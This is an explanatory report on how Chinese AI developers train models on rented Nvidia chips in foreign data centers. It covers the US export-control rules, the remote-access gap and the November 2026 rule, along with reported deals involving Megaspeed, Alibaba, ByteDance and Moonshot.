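# Chinese AI developers' use of offshore data centers and rented foreign chips

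## What is offshore training, and why was it legal to rent chips that could not be sold?

Offshore training means training an artificial intelligence model for a company based in China on chips located outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. During training, thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text, images or code for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Most of the chips used in offshore training come from the American company Nvidia. They may be in a data center in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, while the engineers who direct them stay in Beijing or Hangzhou. The engineers send instructions over a network and can retrieve the finished model the same way. Using chips like this, without taking delivery of them, is called remote access.

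The practice matters because of US export law. Since October 2022, shipping the most powerful AI chips to China has required a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. For most of that time, BIS presumed it would refuse applications. Yet a Chinese company could rent the same chips abroad, generally without anyone needing a license. BIS (2026) acted against this in November 2026 with a rule on data centers in third countries. Until then, the rentals generally needed no license because of how export law defines an export and because of two letters that BIS officials wrote in 2009 and 2014, before large language models existed.

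### What the chip controls cover

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed a license requirement on exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. The same rule restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for factories in China that make advanced chips. The government had already sent the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports in late August, according to an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

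Officials explained their reasoning more fully a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised the chip controls. They argued that models trained on such chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and could strengthen its high-tech surveillance. They also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately joins civilian and military technology, made it hard for exporters to identify purely civilian buyers.

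The October 2023 revision made three relevant changes, starting with the technical test. BIS had learned that some chips just below the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well as restricted chips, so it rewrote the limits around a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It also added a limit on performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by chip area, to prevent buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into something as powerful as the restricted ones. A chip made for data centers fell into the strictest class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips could still go to China if the exporter notified BIS in advance and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

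The revision also extended the license requirement, which had covered China and, since January 2023, Macau, to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS worried that chips would be sent onward from there. The agency's default was to approve licenses for most buyers in the added countries.

The headquarters test was the change most relevant to offshore training. Under the 2022 rule, an exporter looked mainly at where the chip was going. A Chinese cloud company with a subsidiary in Singapore could therefore order controlled chips for a data center there, and BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. From November 17, 2023, an exporter needed a license to ship the chips almost anywhere in the world if it knew they were destined for a company that was headquartered,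 or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS said it did not want such companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. The test is still in force, and on May 31, 2026, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to remind exporters that the test covers Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

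After 2023, a Chinese company needed a license to have export-controlled chips shipped to an overseas subsidiary, but it could still rent access to chips that someone else owned.

The restrictions on sales loosened in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses to sell China the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 still needs a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply. The change does not cover Nvidia's newer and faster generations.

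### How to measure chips and training runs

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The speed is for "dense" operations, so it excludes a shortcut that makes some chips appear twice as fast by skipping zeros. The Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers because it runs twice as fast on them. The older A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the 4,800 line.

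Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the stock's combined peak speed. A hundred A100s make about 32 H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but a little crude. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak speed is the same, even though it has considerably more memory and is better for some work.

The 2022 and 2023 controls on AI chips applied to each chip individually. BIS told a company that had asked about overlapping rules that the main AI-chip categories depend on the performance of a single chip, while an older category for computers depends on the combined performance of many. One H100 for a university in Shanghai needed a license, just as ten thousand did. The test did not measure how much computing a Chinese company did.

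For that one needs a different unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of, and the usual way to state the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (The similar-looking "FLOP per second" is a speed.) The total follows from four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and hardware failures and restarts also take up hours of a large run. Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilization. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the run uses 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. With 1,000 A100s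 at the same utilization, the job would take about 95 days.

Under this formula, a company with few chips can still reach a large total amount of computation if it is willing to run them for longer. Renting the chips instead of owning them changes neither the calculation nor the resulting model.

### Four ways to reach a controlled chip

Journalists often conflate several ways for a Chinese company to get access to chips that it may not freely import. They differ in who holds the chips and where the chips are located, and most of the law depends on those two facts.

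| Route | Who holds the chips | Where they run | Position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental from a US cloud company | The US company | In the United States or abroad | No export license needed for the rental |
| Rental from a foreign neocloud | A non-Chinese company whose main business is renting out AI chips | Abroad | No export license needed for the rental, though the neocloud may have needed one to obtain its chips |
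| Lease of a whole facility | A non-Chinese owner, with one Chinese company taking all or most of the capacity | Abroad | Generally treated like other rentals, but closest to the line |
| Smuggling | The Chinese buyer or a reseller | Inside China | Illegal |

Smuggling chips is common enough to be confused with renting them offshore, but this report discusses it only as a contrast. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, has noted reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-run aviation research center and other institutions obtained high-end Nvidia chips through resellers in China despite the ban. Those institutions had the hardware in their own buildings, where no foreign supplier could switch it off, whereas a company that rents chips gets computing time only until the contract ends or the provider cuts the connection.

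A leased facility is hard to classify. If a data center owner in a third country orders 10,000 chips because one Chinese company has agreed to use all of them for years, it is hard to see the owner as the true recipient. The headquarters test applied when an exporter knew that chips were "destined for" a Chinese-owned entity, and an official could have argued that these were. The argument that they were not was probably stronger. In its 2023 rule, BIS said that sending a machine to a repair shop counts as a transfer, but a technician's visit does not, as long as the approved user keeps possession and control of the machine at its own site. By analogy, an owner who kept the servers, the keys and the staff had transferred nothing to its tenant. BIS was writing about repairs, though, so it is uncertain how far the analogy applies, and the status of some past deployments is in dispute.

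### Why renting was not exporting

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover items, meaning physical goods, software and technical know-how. They require a license for certain acts involving those items. Exporting means sending an item out of the United States, reexporting means sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer means giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within a foreign country. If nobody does any of these things with a controlled item, normally no license is required.

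In October 2008 a company asked BIS how its regulations applied to grid and cloud computing, then new businesses. Customers were paying to store data or run programs on somebody else's machines, and the provider could not see what the programs did. BIS (2009) replied on January 13, 2009, that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. The machine stays where it is, and the user receives the results of a calculation.

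Under the letter, the provider also had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service fell outside the regulations. If a foreign user produced data on the provider's machines and took it home, the provider did not become the exporter of that data. The user had the main benefit of the export, and supplying the computing power did not by itself make the provider responsible. This suggests that a cloud company would not become the exporter of an AI model simply because a Chinese customer trained it on the company's servers and then downloaded it, although nobody had asked BIS that question in 2008.

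Five years later, another company asked about online software stores whose customers use a program on the store's server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) followed the earlier reasoning. A foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. The same reasoning applied even to certain encryption software that a foreign government user would have needed a license to download.

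If Nvidia's distributor ships a thousand H100s to a Japanese-owned cloud company in Osaka, the shipment needs no license because Japan is a close ally, and the headquarters test does not block it because the recipient is Japanese. The cloud company can then sell a month's use of the chips to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay in Osaka under the same owner, so by the 2009 reasoning there is no export, reexport or transfer. In that month, the developer can complete a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP on chips that the distributor could not legally have shipped to Beijing.

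Chips installed in the United States were not exported, whoever rented them, because a server that goes from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas never crosses a border.

Most of the press calls this a loophole, which is a fair word for what happened in 2009. Officials answered a question about grid computing, and their answer turned out to cover something nobody had in mind. Both letters also had a narrow scope, since each answered one applicant on one set of facts, and the first included a warning that different facts might bring different obligations. By October 2023, however, BIS knew what the reasoning allowed. A member of the public had written to the agency that Chinese computing work could move to machines in other countries, "possibly including those in the United States", and had cited the 2009 letter and a 2011 BIS opinion on cloud computing. BIS answered that it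 was also concerned and was still evaluating a response. It then asked the public what further rules might be warranted for cloud customers who develop large AI models, and how a provider would recognize such a customer.

It did not act on the concern in that rule. *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), an alert from the law firm Covington, told clients that the 2023 changes placed no restrictions on companies that rent out computing infrastructure. From then on, the gap is better described as a policy choice, or at least a decision to postpone one.

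Some informed observers thought this was the right choice. In *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, its response to BIS's request, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommended against controls on American companies' cloud services to Chinese customers. Its researchers considered Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad the most worrying channel, and the headquarters test already covered those. The argument is reasonable if the main danger is hardware under Chinese control, but weaker if the danger is the trained model, because a developer can train the same model on a rented chip.

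The 2026 rule keeps the old interpretation at least partly in place. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the change as materially narrowing the exemption for remote use. BIS applied the new license requirement to shipments of chips into data centers, over which its authority was never in doubt.

### What stayed illegal

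Renting chips was generally lawful, but not for every customer or purpose. The most important exception concerns blacklists, of which the US government keeps more than one. The Treasury Department's sanctions can forbid services as well as goods, and BIS reminded its correspondent in 2009 that serving certain countries or persons might need a Treasury license. A cloud company that rented chips to a person under full Treasury sanctions would have been breaking the law, even if BIS's export rules allowed the rental.

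The Commerce Department's Entity List names companies to which nobody may ship specified items without a license. As BIS explained in 2023, its requirements apply to exports, reexports and transfers in which a listed company is a party. For some listed companies, chiefly ones tied to supercomputers, the license requirement also covers foreign-made items used to develop or produce their products. But an ordinary listing applies to shipments of items. Companies noticed early that if renting computing time involves no shipment, a company with an ordinary listing could rent too.

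Separate rules restricted weapons work. An American person or company needs a license for any service that it knows will directly assist in making or using chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries, and BIS held in 2009 that cloud computing counts as such a service. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the requirement by ignoring an obvious sign. But the requirement did little to restrain ordinary commercial rentals, because a provider that could not see its customer's programs and had no duty to ask who the customer was would seldom know enough to trigger it. In May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training, on a Chinese party's behalf, models that could support weapons of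 mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had violated no export rule.

The hardware side of the deal could also break the law. A data center operator committed an export offense if it lied about the recipient or intended use to obtain chips, for example by concealing a Chinese parent, and renting the chips out afterward did not undo the offense. Moving the servers to China without a license was a violation even if the operator had first rented them out lawfully in Malaysia for a year. A license could also restrict who used the machines. In the 2009 letter, BIS said that if it had approved a computer's export on condition that certain nationals not use it, the condition would generally still bind a cloud provider, although it made an allowance for pooled systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. In countries where the chips needed a license,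 this gave Washington some control over who operators' customers were years before the 2026 rule.

### The first reported rentals

Reports of Chinese companies using the route, or something close to it, began within months of the first controls. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to A100s. The chips could have been in China, since A100s that arrived before October 2022 did so lawfully, so the case is better evidence about the Entity List than about offshore training. It shows that a company to which American suppliers could not freely ship could still rent American chips by the hour.

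In 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle on US soil. The story, relayed by Data Center Dynamics, cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the arrangement. It also said that China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, had looked for a similar deal with other providers. Another source said that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest cloud companies, had talked with Nvidia about setting up data centers in the United States. Nvidia said that it supported new AI data centers in the country and did not address the talks.

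Two small American cloud companies, which the story did not name, had turned down requests to rent out H100s because doing so "seemed to go against the spirit" of the restrictions. They evidently thought the rentals were legal, which is a sign of how people in the trade understood the law at the time.

Juro Osawa and Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. They also reported that many smaller providers, some American and many others European or Asian, offered Nvidia servers to Chinese customers. Offers are weaker evidence than contracts, and a contract for chips may cover running finished models for users as well as training new ones. But a Chinese developer looking for controlled chips evidently had a choice of suppliers on three continents, and under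 BIS's reading of the law at the time, most of them had no reason to ask where a customer was from.

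## How does a Chinese developer train a model in a foreign data center?

A Chinese developer that trains a model abroad usually depends on at least two other companies, one that owns the chips and one that owns the building that houses them. The developer signs the contracts through a subsidiary, often in Singapore. It sends its data and code abroad, runs the training job remotely, and downloads the trained model as a very large file of numbers. The contracts are private, and the best information about them so far comes from a company in serious trouble.

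That company is Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud. The US government blacklisted it on November 23, 2026, citing the risk that advanced chips would end up illegally in China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) includes Reuters' list of the largest. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment, so the records are better evidence of how such contracts work than of what was delivered. Reuters' main story, which AsiaOne published as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), adds that the records do not show hardware reaching China.

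### Who buys the chips and who runs the building

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers. One of these is Aivres, a California firm with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order with Aivres for 249 "computing modules" containing Nvidia's GB300, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The price was $804 million, plus $136 million for additional components. Together that is about $3.8 million per module, so each module is almost certainly a full rack of 72 chips.

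The neocloud often rents the building. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia. Megaspeed was to pay $897 million over seven years, or about $111 per kilowatt per month, and provide a $300 million bank guarantee. Typically, the landlord supplies the hall, electricity and cooling, while the neocloud brings the servers and runs them. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) describes the same split at Aolani, another neocloud, which plans to take space at several Malaysian sites and supply and operate the chips itself.

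The Chinese customer is last in the chain but pays early. In the Megaspeed records, the customer is often Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440, under an agreement running through March 2028. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million a module, not far below what Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres four months later. If the records are accurate and the equipment was similar, the customer put up most of the price of the machines before using them.

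Speedmatrix very probably bought those 249 GB300 racks, with their 17,928 chips, to fill one of the agreements listed in the Alibaba entries. This $1.1 billion supplementary agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), with delivery due by February 28, 2026. Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops on dense 16-bit numbers, so 249 racks provide exactly 44,820 petaflops.

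The match allows a rough estimate of the hourly price, which Reuters's list does not give. If the $1.1 billion is the whole fee and the capacity is available from the delivery date until the main agreement ends at the end of March 2028, the customer gets 762 days, or about 328 million chip-hours, at roughly $3.35 each. Either assumption could be wrong. The neocloud also risks having no customer for part of a seven-year building lease, because the customer has committed only until 2028.

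Speedmatrix formally owned the chips, which mattered because the headquarters test depended on who received the hardware. But Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, reported that Speedmatrix pledged specified computing and network equipment to its customer, Apex, in June 2024 as security in case Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. If Apex had taken possession of controlled chips, it would probably have needed a US license.

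Owners elsewhere have also signed up customers before buying hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million only after INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had agreed to use them. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund whose manager secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center.

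A tenant's contract can also appear in the owner's loan documents. Nscale, a British neocloud, borrowed $105 million to finance 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway, or about $45,600 a chip. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the loan agreement names a cloud contract with a Singapore company called Spring. The agreement does not mention ByteDance, but the Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary.

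Leases vary widely in size and length. Tenants can rent by the chip-hour, the smallest unit, on machines they may share with other customers. Bigger customers reserve a cluster, a fixed set of connected machines, for their exclusive use over months or years. The biggest lease a whole hall or more. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes one such deal, between ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia. The Megaspeed records include monthly service agreements, for $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024, and the agreement that runs to 2028.

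Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms could also install their own server cabinets in Southeast Asian data centers. If the cabinets held controlled chips, the headquarters test made this legally different from renting.

### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that Huang and Lin did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data, planning to train a model there and bring it back to China.

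Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts.

A server of this kind usually holds eight chips, so 300 servers would hold about 2,400. Huang and Lin did not specify the chip. If the chips were H100s running at 40% utilization, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days.

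The engineers flew because they thought an internet transfer could take months. Sending 80 terabytes over a steady link of one gigabit per second takes 7.4 days, so a company with a dedicated line of that speed would have had little reason to fly. The engineers were apparently expecting something like 100 megabits per second, which would take 74 days. That speed is plausible for traffic leaving China, where ordinary international connections are congested and filtered and private lines are expensive.

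The original report gives 80 terabytes for all 60 drives together, or about 1.3 per drive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* counted 80 terabytes for each drive and gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, but no hard drive on sale in early 2025 held close to 80 terabytes.

The developer had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a Singapore subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data center asked it to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The year before, it had packed the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time it split them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at customs.

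None of this proves an offense. But in an August 2026 article, the Chinese business magazine Caijing listed hiding the real controller behind a shell company and deceiving the provider among the practices that US rules already punished (republished by Wallstreetcn as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, "Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power"). In this case, however, the provider knew who its customer was, and the new entity seems to have been set up to satisfy the auditors.

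Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), the ministry also said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. It added that circumventing export controls was illegal.

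### What crosses the border

Training data is usually the largest thing a developer sends out of China. The training code, the commands engineers send during a run and the logs they get back are tiny by comparison. After training, the developer transfers the finished model to China. Its size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, usually two or fewer. At two bytes each, a model with 250 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes.

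| What is sent | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in the hard-drive case | 80 terabytes | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| Model with 250 billion parameters | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Model with 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 terabytes | 5.2 days | 12 hours | 75 minutes |

A developer can therefore transfer a mid-sized model across the border overnight, even on a slow connection. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that the American rules stop chips from entering China but do not stop a company from exporting its data, training a model and importing the result. He has an interest in the business because GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which operates data centers across Southeast Asia. Still, his description fits how BIS interpreted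 its own rules at the time.

China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, restrict what data may leave the country. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules in March 2024 on when a company needs a government security assessment before exporting data. It needs one to export "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector. It also needs one to export the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information, such as medical records, about more than 10,000.

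These rules don't obviously target most of the data used to train a general-purpose model, such as public web pages, software code and books, although web pages contain personal information too. They apply more clearly to data such as a bank's customer files. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so they have to customize models on local clients' data in China (republished in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). The law is closer to a permit system than a ban, but companies evidently find it simpler to keep this work in China.

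### "Train outside, infer inside"

Several people in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise they call 外训内推, "train outside, infer inside". The companies train models on chips abroad, then run the finished models in China to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

Engineers in Beijing can train a model in a distant data center because almost all of the traffic stays inside the cluster. The chips exchange results many times a minute, over cables a few meters or a few hundred meters long. The link to Beijing carries only instructions and progress reports, which don't need an immediate reply. If the link fails for an hour, the run can continue, and if the run itself fails, the engineers can restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

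Serving users in China from a foreign data center is harder than training a model there, mainly because every question would cross an unreliable border link and many questions contain personal information that Chinese law restricts. Network delay, the usual explanation, is probably a smaller problem. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from southern Malaysia, and light in optical fiber makes the round trip in about 45 milliseconds. Real connections are slower, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the difference. Delay matters more for voice conversations and for software that makes many short requests in a row.

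Chip supply is another reason to train abroad. Experts quoted by Caijing said that China had plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end kind needed for very large training runs. The article also cited a government figure that only about 71% of the rack space in Chinese computing facilities was in use in June 2026. The Financial Times found that companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference, but most still preferred Nvidia's for training.

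The slogan applies to serving users in China. Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, so an Nvidia cluster in Malaysia that counts toward a Chinese company's computing power may not be used for training. Training and inference also overlap more than they once did. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers is inference, but it can run abroad because no customer is involved.

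### The drawbacks of renting

In January 2026 Nvidia presented Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and named American customers for it but no Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI companies had begun negotiating to rent Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which relayed the report, such renters could expect small allocations, cross-border delay, sometimes queues, and little freedom to customize the machines. Their timetable would also depend on when another company's data center was ready.

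A small allocation of chips is the most damaging of these constraints. A developer with fewer chips per project trains smaller models or waits longer for each result, and it can test fewer ideas in a year. Limited freedom to customize is also a disadvantage, because the large American cloud companies tune their software closely to hardware they control, while a tenant generally has to accept the network and storage that the owner installed. Some chips fail every few days in a big cluster, and the tenant relies on the owner's technicians to replace them. Insiders told the Journal that renting Blackwell chips had already been expensive and awkward.

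These difficulties affect small customers more than large ones. A startup renting a few hundred servers has to take what is available. Earlier in 2025, a Beijing company took over a lease on 200 servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. A customer that pays billions of dollars in advance can have racks bought for its sole use. Tom's Hardware conceded that developers that manage to rent enough systems may train their models "without much hassle". By the end of 2026, the license requirement in the November 2026 rule was a more basic obstacle to the Rubin plans.

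Even large tenants can be cut off, and a problem at any link in the chain can be the cause. DayOne had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia to Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne decided to end the relationship after the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix. According to Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, DayOne began contacting its lenders one day after the blacklisting and said it would formally end the relationship within 90 days. Whoever was using the chips there had no contract with DayOne and probably no say in the decision.

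A government can also intervene directly. Nscale must now apply for a US license to keep renting chips to ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The company has 90 days to obtain the license, and approval is not guaranteed. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) put Nscale's agreements with Chinese customers at about $3 billion, including Tencent's plan to lease capacity in Indonesia with about 6,000 GB300 chips.

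A tenant that loses its cluster can keep its model if it has been copying checkpoints elsewhere. A full checkpoint is several times larger than the finished weights because it also stores the running averages used to adjust the weights at the next step. For a model with 250 billion parameters, it might be 3.5 terabytes, which takes about eight hours to copy at one gigabit per second. The tenant may have more trouble recovering money it has already paid. Apex, which Washington blacklisted on the same day as Megaspeed, had paid that company and other Southeast Asian suppliers roughly $4.2 billion up front, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. Alibaba disputes the listing and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

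## Which Chinese developers have trained abroad, and how strong is the evidence?

Alibaba and ByteDance have very probably trained large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, very probably trained Kimi K3 on chips that US rules bar from sale to China, but it is less clear where those chips were. DeepSeek seems to train its models in China. The companies have said little about this, so the evidence comes from unnamed sources, US officials and financing documents.

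A rental contract does not prove that anyone trained a model, because the tenant may be using the chips to serve users abroad instead. Documents can usually establish who rented the chips, but most of what is known about how the tenant used them comes from anonymous sources.

### Alibaba

The main evidence for training abroad is a Financial Times report from November 2025, which The Irish Times republished. Two people with direct knowledge said Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest large language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A data center operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" and said the business was legal.

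The report named the companies' model families, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, but no particular version, building or number of chips. Neither company replied to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The accounts of two people with direct knowledge are limited evidence for a claim about the main models of two very large companies, though they are a reasonable basis for a news story. It is also unclear whether each source knew about both companies. The timing makes their account more believable, because Chinese companies could buy H20s and train at home until April 2025, and losing that option gave them a strong reason to look abroad.

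The evidence that Alibaba rents chips abroad is much stronger. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, Bloomberg reviewed documents that describe Alibaba accessing Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that Washington later blacklisted. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Alibaba and Megaspeed either declined to comment or did not respond.

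The Megaspeed contract approvals that Reuters reviewed, which include multibillion-dollar deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, also connect Alibaba to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Two news organizations have now seen documents showing this connection, though the two sets may overlap, so they are not fully independent.

Neither set of documents proves what the chips were for. Alibaba also sells cloud services, so some of the Malaysian capacity could be for customers in Southeast Asia whose work doesn't involve Qwen. Together with the Financial Times's sources, the documents make it very likely that Alibaba trained some of its models abroad, but they don't show how much of the rented capacity went to training.

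### ByteDance

The evidence that ByteDance has trained abroad comes from the same two unnamed people. Reports of its access to computing abroad are broader than for any other Chinese developer, naming it as a tenant on three continents. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting from Oracle in the United States, and the Financial Times identified a ByteDance subsidiary in the loan documents for Nscale's Norwegian cluster.

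The third case is Malaysia, where ByteDance uses B200 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance secured the chips through the neocloud Aolani. ByteDance is a key customer of Aolani, which gets priority when chips are scarce because it is a "Tier-1" customer of Nvidia.

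Nvidia told Zuhair that the export rules "by design" allow companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries. It added that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before any hardware ships. Nvidia was defending its general business of selling to companies like Aolani. But it was answering a question about ByteDance, and it did not deny the arrangement, though it did not confirm it either.

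There is no good evidence that any of these three rentals was used for training, and ByteDance has an unusually plausible reason to rent chips for inference (running finished models) instead. It owns TikTok, whose users are all outside mainland China, and it sells AI services abroad. It also uses Nvidia chips for inference. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found a ByteDance vacancy for an engineer to build its system for serving language models, using CUDA (Nvidia's programming software) and a library that Nvidia optimized for this purpose. ByteDance could therefore plausibly be using a hall of B200s in Malaysia only for inference. The evidence that it also trains models in the region comes from the Financial Times's sources.

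### Moonshot

On July 17, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Five days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

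Later accounts have tended to drop the word "likely". In August, the Caijing article that Wallstreetcn republished described Kratsios as saying outright that Moonshot used a GB300 cluster in Thailand to train its models. In the post, he claimed to know that Moonshot had used the chips, but he only inferred that it had trained on them. He also made that inference about "its AI models" in general, although he had named K3 in the accusation about distillation.

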